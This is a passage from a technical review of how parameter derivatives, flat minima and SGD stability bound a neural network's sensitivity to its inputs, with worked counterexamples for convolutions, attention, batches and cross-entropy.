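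The theorem thus gives only a conditional conclusion about training. Dherin and colleagues state that pressure towards small parameter derivatives also pushes the input gradient to be small if the sum of the T_l² shrinks more slowly than the squared parameter derivatives. According to the 2021 paper, the conditions should be favourable early in training, when the spectral norms are small, and less favourable as those norms grow.

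### Sensitivity to each layer's own input

Chen and colleagues avoid the circularity by changing what they bound. For each layer they take the derivative of the output with respect to that layer's own input, ∂f/∂h_(l−1) = J_l W_l. The first-layer inequality applies to each layer in turn, as if the network started there:

‖J_l W_l‖₂ ≤ (‖W_l‖₂ / ‖h_(l−1)‖) · ‖∂f/∂W_l‖_F.

Summing over the layers and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

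Σ_l ‖J_l W_l‖₂ ≤ √(Σ_l ‖W_l‖₂²/‖h_(l−1)‖²) · √(Σ_l ‖∂f/∂W_l‖_F²).

The bound contains no Jacobian of earlier layers. Its second factor contains the weight derivatives of every layer, so replacing that factor with the full parameter Jacobian loosens the bound only slightly. The same replacement loosens the first-layer bound much more.

However, the sum on the left includes changes that no input can cause. In the example, the output's sensitivity to x is 2.24 and its sensitivity to h_1 is ‖W_2‖ = 100.01, for a sum of about 102.2. The bound on the sum is 129.9. Nearly all of this comes from the weight of 100 on the third unit, which is off at x and stays off under any small enough input change. The bound is correct and fairly tight for the sum, but nearly 60 times too large as a bound on ∇ₓf alone.

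The sum also changes when we rescale the layers. In the example, rescaling by c = 10 lowers the sensitivity to h_1 from 100 to 10. Multiplying each sensitivity by the length of the layer's input repairs this:

‖h_(l−1)‖ · ‖J_l W_l‖₂ ≤ ‖W_l‖₂ · ‖∂f/∂W_l‖_F.

Rescaling whole layers leaves both sides unchanged. Chen and colleagues show that the right-hand side, averaged over the training data and summed over layers, approximately equals a sharpness measure that Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama designed in 2019 to be unaffected by rescaling.

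### Skip connections

The function f(x) = x + max(0, wx) has a skip connection around its only weight. At x = 1 and w = −1 the unit is off, so the derivative with respect to w is 0, but the derivative with respect to x is 1.

For a single layer, the earlier repair was to add a separate term for the direct route. In a network built entirely of such layers, the terms combine neatly. Suppose h_l = h_(l−1) + σ(W_l h_(l−1) + b_l) for every layer but the last, and the output is W_L h_(L−1) + b_L. The chain rule for one layer is

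∂f/∂h_(l−1) = ∂f/∂h_l + J_l W_l.

Starting from ∂f/∂h_(L−1) = W_L and working back to the input,

∇ₓf = W_L + J_(L−1) W_(L−1) + … + J_1 W_1.

Each J_l W_l is the same product as before, so

‖∇ₓf‖₂ ≤ ‖W_L‖₂ + Σ_(l<L) (‖W_l‖₂ / ‖h_(l−1)‖) · ‖∂f/∂W_l‖_F.

Chen and colleagues derive this inequality by bounding how much the sensitivity changes across one layer and adding up the changes. The deeper layers help here because the input reaches each of them directly, so the bound doesn't need the Jacobian of earlier layers. If all the weight derivatives in the sum are small, the network may be as sensitive as its last matrix alone, but not much more.

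The same argument covers residual blocks with several layers inside, provided the block first multiplies its input by a single dense matrix, which is then W_l. Many designs normalise the vector before this multiplication, for instance by dividing it by its standard deviation. The derivative of the normalisation step then becomes an extra factor in each term, and this factor can be large when the vector's entries are nearly equal.

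### Weights used at several positions

A convolution, the standard layer for images, slides a small window across the image. At each position it multiplies the window's contents, called a patch, by the same matrix W. Similarly, many layers in a transformer multiply every token, a vector that represents a piece of text or of an image, by the same matrix.

Let c_1, …, c_T be the patches or tokens, and let g_t be the derivative of a single output with respect to Wc_t, written as a column. A change in W acts at every position at once, so the weight derivative is a sum of outer products:

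∂f/∂W = g_1c_1ᵀ + … + g_Tc_Tᵀ.

The terms of this sum can cancel. The smallest example has one weight and two positions:

f = w·x₁ − w·x₂.

At x = (1, 1), the derivative with respect to w is x₁ − x₂ = 0, but the input gradient is (w, −w), with norm √2·|w|. We can therefore make the sensitivity as large as we like by increasing |w|, while the weight derivative stays zero. A bias shared by the two positions would also cancel.

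The argument fails here because we can't exchange the input change for a weight change. Raising x₁ alone raises the output by w times the change. To match this by changing w, we would have to alter the first product and leave the second alone, but since x₁ = x₂, any change to w changes both products by the same amount. A matching weight change always exists for a single position, but with several positions, the same weight change has to match the input change at all of them.

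The inequality can fail even if we count the parameters of other layers. Suppose the output layer is trained too, so that f = v₁wx₁ + v₂wx₂ with v = (1, −1) and w = 1. At x = (1, 1) the derivative with respect to w is 0 and the derivatives with respect to v are (1, 1), so the full parameter Jacobian has norm √2. The first layer acts on x as the identity matrix, which has spectral norm 1. With all the parameters counted, the first-layer inequality would be √2 ≤ (1/√2) · √2 = 1, which is false. Halving w and doubling v leaves the function unchanged but reduces the right-hand side to 1/4.

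### When the bound can be repaired

Collect the patches as the columns of a matrix H and the vectors g_t as the columns of a matrix Δ. The sum of outer products is then a single matrix product:

∂f/∂W = ΔHᵀ.

Let σ_min(H) be the smallest factor by which H stretches any vector. It is zero if the columns of H are linearly dependent. Each row of ΔHᵀ is H applied to a row of Δ, so it is at least σ_min(H) times as long as that row. Therefore, if σ_min(H) is not zero,

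‖Δ‖_F ≤ ‖∂f/∂W‖_F / σ_min(H).

The derivative of the output with respect to the tokens is WᵀΔ, whose norm is at most ‖W‖₂‖Δ‖_F. Together these give

‖∂f/∂H‖_F ≤ (‖W‖₂ / σ_min(H)) · ‖∂f/∂W‖_F.

With one token, H is a single column and σ_min(H) is its Euclidean norm, so the inequality reduces to the first-layer one. With several outputs, the inequality holds for each output and therefore for the Frobenius norms of the full derivatives.

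If patches overlap, one pixel belongs to several columns of H, and its derivative is the sum of their contributions. For a 3 × 3 window that moves one pixel at a time, each pixel lies in at most nine patches. A sum of nine numbers is at most three times the square root of the sum of their squares, so the bound on the image gradient is three times as large as without overlap.

For example, let f = w·c_1 − w·c_2, where w is a vector of weights and c_1 and c_2 are now vectors of length 1 with inner product 0.98. The weight derivative is c_1 − c_2, whose length is √(2 − 1.96) = 0.2. The singular values of H are √1.98 and √0.02, so σ_min(H) is 0.141. The corrected bound is ‖w‖ · 0.2/0.141 = √2 · ‖w‖, which is exactly the norm of the gradient. Dividing by the total length of the input, √2, would give 0.141 · ‖w‖, a tenth of the true value.

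The repair needs at least as many entries in each patch as there are patches, and the first layer of a typical image network has far fewer. With a 3 × 3 window on a 32 × 32 colour image, there are 1,024 patches of 27 entries each. These patches must be linearly dependent, so σ_min(H) is zero and the repair gives no bound. For each unit type, or filter, the vector of backward signals has 1,024 entries, but the weight derivative contains only 27 weighted sums of them. At least 997 linearly independent patterns could therefore be added to the backward signals without changing the weight derivative. Knowledge of the later layers might rule out some of these patterns.

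The bound works better for the first layer of an image transformer, because its patches are larger and don't overlap. Cutting a 224 × 224 colour image into 16 × 16 squares gives 196 patches of 768 numbers each, which can be linearly independent. They are not if two patches are identical, as when part of the background is plain white. If two patches are nearly identical, σ_min(H) is small and the bound is correspondingly weak.

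We can always get a bound by recording each position's derivative before summing. Position t contributes g_tc_tᵀ, whose norm is ‖g_t‖‖c_t‖, so dividing by ‖c_t‖ recovers ‖g_t‖ wherever the patch c_t isn't zero. But a program that does this already has the vectors g_t and could compute the input gradient directly. Sharpness also depends on the summed derivative, so we can't infer the size of the separate terms from a flat minimum.

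### Attention

Attention looks like a harder case than convolution, because each token influences an attention layer's output in three ways, through its query, its key and its value. The layer computes these by multiplying the token by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. It then compares each query with all the keys to determine how much each value contributes to the output.

The comparison is nonlinear, but it happens after the multiplications. We can therefore stack the three matrices into one tall matrix W and treat everything that follows as the rest of the network. If Δ holds the derivatives with respect to the queries, keys and values, stacked in the same order, then

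∂f/∂W = ΔHᵀ  and  ∂f/∂H = WᵀΔ,

just as for any other layer that multiplies each token by the same matrix. The same repair applies, under the same condition that the tokens are linearly independent. A prompt with more tokens than each token has entries cannot meet this condition, and neither can one in which two tokens have identical vectors. A skip connection around the attention layer adds its direct term, as before. All this concerns the derivative at one input. Whether any single constant limits the sensitivity of attention at all inputs is a separate question.

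### How far the published proofs reach

In *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, Ma and Ying count convolutional, residual and recurrent networks, "and even transformers", among the architectures in which x enters only through W_1x. Their description of the form is defensible. A convolution multiplies the whole image by one large matrix M, which contains the entries of W repeated among many zeros, and the formula ∇ₓf = J_1M also holds.

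The other formula, which says that the weight derivative is J_1 times the input, is the step that fails. It holds for the derivative with respect to M when every entry of M varies independently. But training varies the entries of W, and changing one entry changes all its copies in M. The sharpness therefore uses the sum of the derivatives over positions, and the cancellation example applies to that sum.

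Architecture by architecture, the position is as follows.

| Network | Does the first-layer inequality hold? |
|---|---|
| Dense first layer, any later layers | Yes |
| Residual network with a dense first layer and no skip around it | Yes |
| Residual network with a skip around the first layer | Only with an added term for the direct route |
| Convolutional first layer | Not in general; small windows on large images rule out the repair |
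| Recurrent network, which applies the same input matrix at each time step | Only with σ_min(H) in place of ‖x‖, and independent inputs |
| Transformer, first layer applied to each patch or token | Only with σ_min(H) in place of ‖x‖, and independent patches or tokens |

Ma and Ying add that x may also stand for fixed features computed from the raw data. The inequality then bounds the sensitivity to the features. To bound the sensitivity to the raw data, we have to multiply this bound by the spectral norm of the features' Jacobian with respect to the raw data, which may be large.

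Chen and colleagues state their bound on the summed sensitivities for all linear layers, "including any convolution layers", but their derivation treats the weight derivative as one outer product per example. The bound fails for f = w·x₁ − w·x₂, with w as the only parameter, where the right-hand side is 0 and the left-hand side is √2·|w|. Their treatment of residual layers is sound, but it assumes a dense matrix inside the skip connection. For transformers, they rely on a correlation measured across 181 trained models. Dherin and colleagues make a narrower claim. Their proof explicitly assumes dense layers, though many of their experiments use a convolutional residual network. Such experiments may show that input and parameter derivatives are correlated in practice, but the first-layer inequality alone can't explain this for these architectures.

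In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) study when image generators reproduce their training data. Their theory still assumes a model of this form, and they correctly note that most architectures satisfy the assumption. But the assumption alone does not let parameter gradients bound input gradients. Each weight must also act only once per input, or the patches must be linearly independent.

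### Batches of examples

Training usually computes the gradient of the average loss over a batch of n examples. The first layer's weights are then shared between examples, and the algebra is the same as for shared positions. Let the columns of X be the inputs x_i, and let the columns of Δ be the vectors g_i, where g_i is the derivative of example i's loss with respect to its own z_1. For a dense first layer, the batch gradient is

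∂ℒ/∂W_1 = (1/n) ΔXᵀ,

where ℒ is the average loss. The derivative of example i's loss with respect to its own input is W_1ᵀg_i.

The terms can cancel here too. Suppose the model is f = wx with w = 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the batch has two examples, both with x = 1, with targets 0 and 2. The errors are 1 and −1, and so are the weight gradients and the input gradients. The weight gradients cancel, so the batch gradient is zero even though neither input gradient is. Training on these two examples would end at this point, since w = 1 fits them best.

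Dherin and colleagues make the condition explicit by expanding the squared norm of the batch gradient:

‖∂ℒ/∂θ‖² = (1/n²) (Σ_i ‖∂ℓ_i/∂θ‖² + Σ_(i≠j) ⟨∂ℓ_i/∂θ, ∂ℓ_j/∂θ⟩),

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i and the angle brackets denote an inner product. In the two-example batch, the first sum is 2 and the second is −2. A small batch gradient implies small gradients for the individual examples only if the inner products are positive, or at least not too negative. For networks with several outputs, they impose a similar condition on the gradients of different outputs, which can also cancel within one example's loss.

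If the inputs in the batch are linearly independent, the earlier repair gives

√(Σ_i ‖∂ℓ_i/∂x_i‖²) ≤ (n‖W_1‖₂ / σ_min(X)) · ‖∂ℒ/∂W_1‖_F.

A FashionMNIST image has 784 pixels, so the condition can hold for a batch of 100 images but not for one of 1,000. When it holds, a zero batch gradient implies that every example's input gradient is zero. With a convolutional first layer, the columns include every patch of every image in the batch, so they cannot be independent.

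These conditions matter for a claim in research on memorisation. *Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far a network has memorised an example by adding up the loss on that example over training. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) cites this work and an earlier paper for a link between input gradients and weight gradients, and concludes that input gradients converge during training because weight gradients do. No such link can hold for every network and every mini-batch, since the batch of two examples is a counterexample. A correct version must exclude cancellation, for instance by using each example's weight gradient separately with a dense first layer, or by requiring independent inputs and including the factor 1/σ_min(X).

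Ramesh and colleagues' method does not depend on the link. They measure the norm of the input gradient for each training image, average it over training, and keep the images with the lowest averages. In their comparison of two peacock photographs, the gradient for the typical one fell early and stayed low, while the gradient for the unusual one stayed high for much longer. This is consistent with the algebra, which allows the gradient of a batch to become small while the gradient of an individual example stays large.

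A network may remain sensitive to its input even where the input gradients of the loss converge to zero. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the input gradient of the loss is a sum of the outputs' input gradients, each multiplied by the error in that output. When the network fits an example perfectly, the errors are zero, so the gradient of the loss is zero however steeply the outputs change with the input. For example, the function f = 1000x exactly fits a target of 1000 at x = 1, so its loss has zero gradient there, but changing x by 0.01 changes the output by 10.

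Ma and Ying avoid both difficulties by using the sharpness, which at a minimum with zero training loss equals the average over examples of ‖∂f/∂θ‖². The output derivatives do not vanish along with the errors, and different examples cannot cancel because the norms are squared before averaging. Contributions from different positions within one example can still cancel.

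## What flat minima imply for sensitivity to inputs

The first-layer inequality implies that a network's input derivatives are small whenever its weight derivatives are small. Research on sharpness explains why training tends to keep the weight derivatives small. Sharpness is the trace of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. At a minimum of the loss, it is the sum of the loss's curvatures along each parameter. When sharpness is low, small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and researchers call the minimum flat.

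### Sharpness as an average of squared derivatives

Suppose there are n training examples with inputs x_i and targets y_i, and the loss is half the average squared error, ℒ = (1/2n) Σ_i ‖f(x_i) − y_i‖². Differentiating twice with respect to a single parameter θ_j gives

∂²ℒ/∂θ_j² = (1/n) Σ_i ( ‖∂f(x_i)/∂θ_j‖² + (f(x_i) − y_i)ᵀ ∂²f(x_i)/∂θ_j² ).

If the network fits every example exactly, the errors f(x_i) − y_i are zero and the last term disappears. Adding up over all the parameters gives the sharpness S:

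S = (1/n) Σ_i ‖∂f(x_i)/∂θ‖_F².

When a network fits its training data exactly, sharpness is the average squared Frobenius norm of the parameter Jacobian. Ma and Ying use this identity for a single output in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, and Chen and colleagues prove it for several outputs.

Training usually stops slightly short of an exact fit. Chen and colleagues show that if every error is smaller than ε, the two sides of the identity differ by at most mMε, where m is the number of parameters and M bounds the second derivatives of f. With a million parameters, the bound is useful only if the errors are tiny. For layered ReLU networks, the identity is more accurate than the bound suggests, because the output is a linear function of any single weight or bias as long as no unit switches on or off. In that case ∂²f/∂θ_j² is zero, and the identity holds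 however large the errors are.

The first layer's weight derivative is part of the parameter Jacobian, so squaring the first-layer inequality and averaging over the training inputs gives

(1/n) Σ_i ‖∇ₓf(x_i)‖_F² ≤ (‖W_1‖₂² / min_i ‖x_i‖²) · S.

In the running example, let (3, 4) be the only training input and −5 its target. The network fits this example exactly, so S equals the sum of the squared parameter derivatives, which is 126. The inequality then gives the same bound on the gradient norm as before, 4.49.

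### Why stochastic gradient descent avoids sharp minima

At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch of B training examples, computes the gradient of their average loss, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The learning rate η scales the move. Once a network fits every example, all these gradients are zero and the parameters stop moving. Whether SGD can settle at such a minimum depends on how the parameters move after a small disturbance.

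Take a network with one output and batches of one example. Let v be the parameters' displacement from the minimum, and let a_i be the gradient of f(x_i) with respect to the parameters. To first order, the error on example i is a_iᵀv, and a step on that example changes v to

v − η a_i (a_iᵀv).

This multiplies the error on example i by 1 − η‖a_i‖². If ‖a_i‖² is greater than 2/η, the step overshoots so far that the error grows. In the running example ‖a‖² is 126, so the minimum is unstable for any learning rate above 2/126, about 0.016. At η = 0.02 the factor is −1.52, so each step flips the error's sign and makes it about 1.5 times as large.

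With many examples, a step that reduces one error may increase others, so the theory follows averages over the random draws. Ma and Ying call a minimum k-th order linearly stable if the k-th moments of v stay bounded under these linearised steps. They prove that stability of order k implies, for every parameter θ_j,

(1/n) Σ_i (∂f(x_i)/∂θ_j)^(2k) ≤ 2^k B^(k−1) / η^k.

For k = 1, summing this over the m parameters gives S ≤ 2m/η. This bound doesn't depend on the batch size, because first-order stability concerns only the average of v, and SGD's average step is the same as a step on the full training set. For k ≥ 2, smaller batches tighten the limit on high powers of the derivatives, and therefore constrain examples with unusually large derivatives more tightly.

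The factor m makes the limit on sharpness very loose. One of the networks in Ma and Ying's experiments has about 900,000 parameters, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is about 18 million. Wu and Su (2023) removed this factor in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. For batches of one example, they proved that S ≤ 2/η for networks of any size, which gives a limit of 20 at the same learning rate.

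Their version of stability requires that the Frobenius norm of E[vvᵀ], the matrix of second moments of v, never exceeds its starting value. A short calculation leads from this to the limit. Start with v spread evenly over all directions, so that E[vvᵀ] is the identity matrix, whose trace is m. After one step, the trace is

m − 2ηS + η² · (1/n) Σ_i ‖a_i‖⁴.

The identity has the largest trace of any matrix with its Frobenius norm, so in the stable case this can't exceed m. The average of ‖a_i‖⁴ is at least S², because an average of squares is at least the square of the average. Therefore η²S² ≤ 2ηS, and S ≤ 2/η. If each batch contains B independently drawn examples, the same steps give S ≤ 2B/η. Combined with the bound on the input gradient,

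(1/n) Σ_i ‖∇ₓf(x_i)‖² ≤ (‖W_1‖₂² / min_i ‖x_i‖²) · 2B/η.

Large learning rates and small batches therefore force a lower average sensitivity, as long as ‖W_1‖₂ does not grow enough to offset this. Gradient descent on the full training set constrains sensitivity much less. As Wu and Su note, its stability only limits the largest eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix to 2/η, and the trace can be up to m times that eigenvalue.

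Stability rules out sharp minima, but it doesn't favour the flattest of those that remain. It also describes only the linearised steps, and SGD might circle a minimum too far away for the linear approximation to hold. However, Ma and Ying cite observations that SGD usually settles where the approximation is good.

### A penalty hidden in the step size

Dherin and colleagues rely on a different mechanism, which operates while the loss is still falling. Gradient descent takes steps of finite length, and these don't quite follow the path of steepest descent. Following that path for a time η would change the parameters by −η∇ℒ + (η²/2)H∇ℒ, up to smaller terms, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. An actual step changes them by −η∇ℒ. The two agree if we replace the loss on the path with

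ℒ + (η/4) ‖∇ℒ‖²,

because the gradient of ‖∇ℒ‖² is 2H∇ℒ. So gradient descent behaves as if the loss contained a penalty on its own gradient, an effect called implicit gradient regularisation.

For a batch of B examples, the penalty contains the squared parameter derivatives of each output on each example, each multiplied by the squared error in that output. Unless the gradients of different examples or outputs cancel, the penalty reduces the parameter derivatives with a strength proportional to η/B. The same ratio appears in the stability limit, so both lead to the same prediction for learning rates and batch sizes.

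The penalty's effect is also limited because it goes to zero with the squared errors as the network approaches an exact fit, however sharp the minimum is. Wu and Su add that the approximation is valid only for a finite time, so it can't explain which minimum SGD ends up in. Stability addresses that question, though the penalty may influence which minima SGD comes near.

### From training inputs to their surroundings

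To extend the bound beyond the training inputs, Ma and Ying exchange an input change for a change in W_1. They assume that the parameter derivative at each training input stays moderate when the parameters move a little. In the simplest case, there must be constants C and ρ such that

‖∂f(x_i)/∂θ at θ′‖ ≤ C (‖∂f(x_i)/∂θ at θ*‖ + 1)

for every θ′ within a distance ρ of the trained parameters θ*. Then every input x within ρ‖x_i‖/‖W_1‖₂ of x_i satisfies

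‖∇ₓf(x)‖ ≤ C (‖W_1‖₂ / ‖x_i‖) (‖∂f(x_i)/∂θ‖ + 1).

How much this proves depends on C. In the running example, a parameter change of length about 0.01 switches the third unit on. The norm of the parameter derivative then jumps from 11.2 to about 510, so C must be at least 42 for any ρ above about 0.01. If the third unit's outgoing weight were 10,000 instead of 100, C would have to be about 4,200, but the sharpness at the training input would still be 126, because the third unit is off there and contributes nothing to it.

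Ma and Ying also derive a bound on the error for new data. They assume that nearly all new inputs lie within a distance δ of some training input, that the target function has a bounded gradient, and that both it and the network have bounded outputs. They need to limit the network's gradient near every training input, but stability limits only the average. Bounding the worst case by n times the average adds a factor of n, which makes the bound proportional to nδ². If the data fill D dimensions, the gaps between n training inputs shrink roughly like n^(−1/D), so nδ² goes to zero only for D below 2, when the data lie along a curve. Higher-order stability relaxes this to D below 2k, although Ma and Ying require D below k. Chen and colleagues object that covering the test data in this way takes a huge training set.

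### Sharpness and sensitivity in trained networks

Ma and Ying tested whether the parameter and input derivatives increase and decrease together. They trained a fully connected network, with three hidden layers of 500 units, on 5,000 FashionMNIST images from five classes. They also trained a version of VGG-11, a convolutional network, on 2,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They varied the learning rate with the batch size fixed at 20, and varied the batch size with the learning rate fixed at 0.1. They ran each setting five times, for 100,000 steps per run, and compared the root-mean-square norms of the two derivatives over the training data.

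The scatter plots show a strong correlation for both networks, though the paper reports no correlation coefficients. Larger learning rates and smaller batches tended to make both kinds of derivative smaller. A 14-layer residual network trained on ten classes of CIFAR-100 behaved similarly. The first-layer inequality alone can't explain the results for the convolutional networks.

Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without momentum, data augmentation or learning-rate schedules, to isolate the effect of SGD. All the networks reached zero training loss. Those trained with higher learning rates or smaller batches had a lower average squared input Jacobian on the training data and higher test accuracy. Runs with momentum and with Adam led to very similar conclusions.

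Learning rate and batch size might affect the input derivatives by some route other than sharpness. Dherin and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by adding a penalty on the squared parameter gradient of the batch loss. Stronger penalties led to smaller input Jacobians. Random errors in the training labels also made the input Jacobian smaller, and earlier theory predicts that such errors reduce the average of ‖∂f/∂θ‖².

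In the most extensive comparison, Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks for each of three combinations of architecture and dataset: VGG-11 on two classes of CIFAR-10, a four-layer fully connected network on FashionMNIST, and LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Within each group, they varied the learning rate, batch size and random starting point. They measured each network's sensitivity as the spectral norm of its input Jacobian, averaged over inputs. Sensitivity correlated positively with sharpness in all three groups.

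The measured sensitivity did not always correlate positively with the bound built from sharpness. In the fully connected networks on FashionMNIST, where the first-layer inequality certainly applies, networks with a higher bound tended to have a lower sensitivity. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the factor that multiplies the sharpness, which contains ‖W_1‖₂ and the input lengths. Since all 100 networks used the same dataset, ‖W_1‖₂ is the likely cause. When they replaced the sharpness with the first layer's weight derivatives, the correlation became positive. The inequality holds in every case, but replacing the first layer's derivatives with those of all layers loosens the bound enough to reverse the ranking of networks. Their bound on the sensitivities summed over all layers correlated positively with the measured sum in every group.

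They also examined 181 pretrained vision transformers. The original quantities require too much computation for these models, so they replaced sharpness with the average rise in loss when random noise changes each weight by around 10% of its size. They also multiplied the sensitivity by the length of the input. Flatter models were generally less sensitive, but a cluster of MobileViT models lay far to one side of the trend and two FastViT models lay far to the other. The correlation disappeared without the adjustments for the sizes of weights and inputs.

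### Sharpness depends on how the parameters represent the function

Rescaling the layers of the running example by c = 10 raises its sharpness from 126 to about 7,302 without changing the function. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that such rescaling can make any flat minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp. High sharpness is therefore not evidence that a network is sensitive to its input.

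Rescaling can make the minimum in the example as sharp as we like, but hardly any flatter. For a general factor c, its sharpness is 52/c² + 73c² + 1, which never falls below about 124. Ma and Ying reply along these lines that flatness may be sufficient for good performance even though it isn't necessary.

The rescaled copies do behave differently in training. With a sharpness of 7,302, the rescaled example is stable only for learning rates up to 0.00027, compared with 0.016 for the original. Large steps therefore drive SGD away from layers with unbalanced weights as well as from sensitive functions, so a fall in sharpness during training could come from better-balanced layers or a less sensitive function.

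Other researchers have looked for measures that rescaling can't change. One of these, relative flatness, combines the second derivatives for the last layer's weight matrix w with the size of w. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, use a simplified version that is large when the loss is sharp, and call it relative sharpness. For one example under cross-entropy, they derive the formula

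‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j),

where φ is the vector that enters the last layer and p_j is the probability assigned to class j.

Opazo (2026) points out in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that this version can still differ between weights that give the same probabilities. Adding the same vector to every row of w shifts all the class scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but ‖w‖² can grow without limit. Centring the rows around zero, by subtracting the average row from each, removes the problem. Another common convention, setting one class's row to zero, doubles the measure on average compared with centring. In five ordinary ResNets, the measure started only 10 to 12% above the centred value, and the gap shrank during training.

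### Cross-entropy

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, for which the sharpness identity has a different form. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact sharpness of a network with two classes and one hidden layer. Let p be the predicted probability of class 1 and q the true label, 0 or 1. Each example contributes its squared parameter derivatives multiplied by p(1 − p), plus a term multiplied by p − q. As the network becomes confident and correct, both factors go to zero, and so does the sharpness, along with the loss.

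The running example shows that flatness can be a misleading guide to input sensitivity. If we turn its output of −5 into a probability and let the true class be the negative one, p is 0.0067 and the sharpness is 126 · p(1 − p) = 126 · 0.00665, about 0.84. Doubling the output layer changes the output to −10 without changing any predicted class. The squared parameter derivatives now total 282, but p(1 − p) has fallen to 0.000045, so the sharpness is 0.013. Doubling the layer has therefore made the minimum about 65 times flatter and the output twice as sensitive to the input.

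Chen and colleagues reply that their inequalities hold for any training loss, as long as we measure sharpness with squared error. They did this for the vision transformers, after passing the outputs through a function that keeps them between 0 and 1. This makes the measurement valid, but it doesn't explain why training would limit the derivatives. The stability of SGD on cross-entropy depends on the curvature of that loss, so it limits only the derivatives weighted by p(1 − p). This weight is close to zero for confident predictions, so stability barely limits the derivatives there.

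### Generalisation and robustness

Interest in flat minima began with generalisation, a network's performance on new data, but the evidence here is mixed. Wu and Su prove that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, low sharpness limits the gap between training and test error, regardless of the number of units. However, in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found many cases where the sharper network was better. They trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR and TinyImageNet, with and without weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation, a method designed to find flat minima.

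Networks trained with these techniques often ended in sharper minima, even by measures that rescaling the layers does not affect, but they generalised better, gave more accurate confidence estimates and coped better with perturbed images. Among networks trained without the techniques, flatter ones tended to generalise better, but this pattern disappeared with augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation. In small artificial problems, classes that lay closer together produced sharper minima even when the network classified all new data correctly.

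Chen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile such results. In their experiments, sharpness correlated more closely with sensitivity than with the generalisation gap. Low sensitivity is not always desirable. For example, a language model asked to find one fact in a long document should change its answer completely when a few words of the question change.

Flatness should be more directly connected to robustness against adversarial examples. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) linked average flatness to robustness under attack. Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness protects a network close to the inputs where we measure it, but not further away. They observed that attacks often move an image out of a sharp region into a large flat one, where the network is confident and wrong. This region is flat because the term p_j(1 − p_j) in their formula is close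 to zero for every class whenever the network is confident, whether or not it is right. Low curvature at an input therefore doesn't indicate that the prediction is correct.

Walter and colleagues also used curvature to compute a radius within which the loss on a training example can rise only slightly. Opazo shows that this radius can be wrong. The derivation treats the gradient of the loss on each example as zero at a minimum, but only the average gradient has to be zero. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, x = 1, two labelled class 1 and one labelled class 0. The best fit gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, and the three gradients cancel although none is zero. Moving x to 0.99 raises the loss on a class-1 example by 0.00232, more than 210 times the increase the formula allows.

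The omission matters in trained networks too. Opazo took five ResNets and 2,048 CIFAR-10 test images and moved the vector φ in the direction that raised the loss fastest. For moves of up to 0.3% of the vector's length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term in every case. Opazo's corrected bound restores the gradient:

rise in loss ≤ ‖g‖‖d‖ + (D²/8)‖d‖²,

where d is the change in φ, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to φ, and D is the largest distance between two rows of w. To convert this into a statement about images, we also need a limit on how far φ can move when the image changes.

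### An average over training inputs

Sharpness bounds the mean of ‖∇ₓf(x_i)‖_F² over the training set. A few inputs can be very sensitive even when this mean is low. With the 5,000 images in Ma and Ying's FashionMNIST experiment, one image's gradient norm could be about 71 times the root mean square if the gradient were zero at all the others.

The formula for S covers only inputs in the training set. Chen and colleagues computed the same average of squared parameter derivatives for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 test images. The average had fallen on the training images once the loss was close to zero, but it rose on the test images during training. It was higher still on misclassified images, and the measured sensitivity to the input followed the same trend.

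## Average and worst-case change: penalising the Frobenius norm

Flat minima limit the input derivatives only indirectly, but training can also penalise these derivatives directly by adding a measure of their size to the loss. The most common choice is the squared Frobenius norm of the input Jacobian, which measures how far a random change to the input moves the output on average. An attacker looks for the worst change, whose effect depends on the spectral norm.

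### Random and worst-case directions

Let δ = εu, where u is a random vector of length 1 with d entries, every direction being equally likely. The squared entries of u sum to 1, so each averages 1/d. The product of two different entries averages zero, because either sign is equally likely. For any fixed row g, the average of (g·u)² is therefore ‖g‖²/d. Summing over the rows of the Jacobian gives, to first order,

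average of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² = ε²‖∇ₓf‖_F²/d.

To first order, the worst δ of length ε changes the output by ε‖∇ₓf‖₂, by the definition of the spectral norm. The ratio of this change to the root-mean-square change from a random δ of the same length is √d · ‖∇ₓf‖₂/‖∇ₓf‖_F.

With a single output, the Jacobian's Frobenius and spectral norms are equal, and the ratio of the worst change to the typical random one is √d. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and the ratio is about 55. The chance that a random direction produces at least a tenth of the worst change is about three in a hundred million. With ten outputs, the ratio lies between 17.5 and 55, depending on how unequal the Jacobian's singular values are.

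The sensitive directions can make up a very small part of the input space. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) identifies seven such directions for a network with 784 inputs. Removing them from adversarial perturbations eliminated roughly two thirds of the perturbations' effect, while removing seven random directions made almost no difference.

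The Frobenius norm includes the change in such directions. It is never smaller than the spectral norm, so making it small also limits the worst first-order change at the same input.

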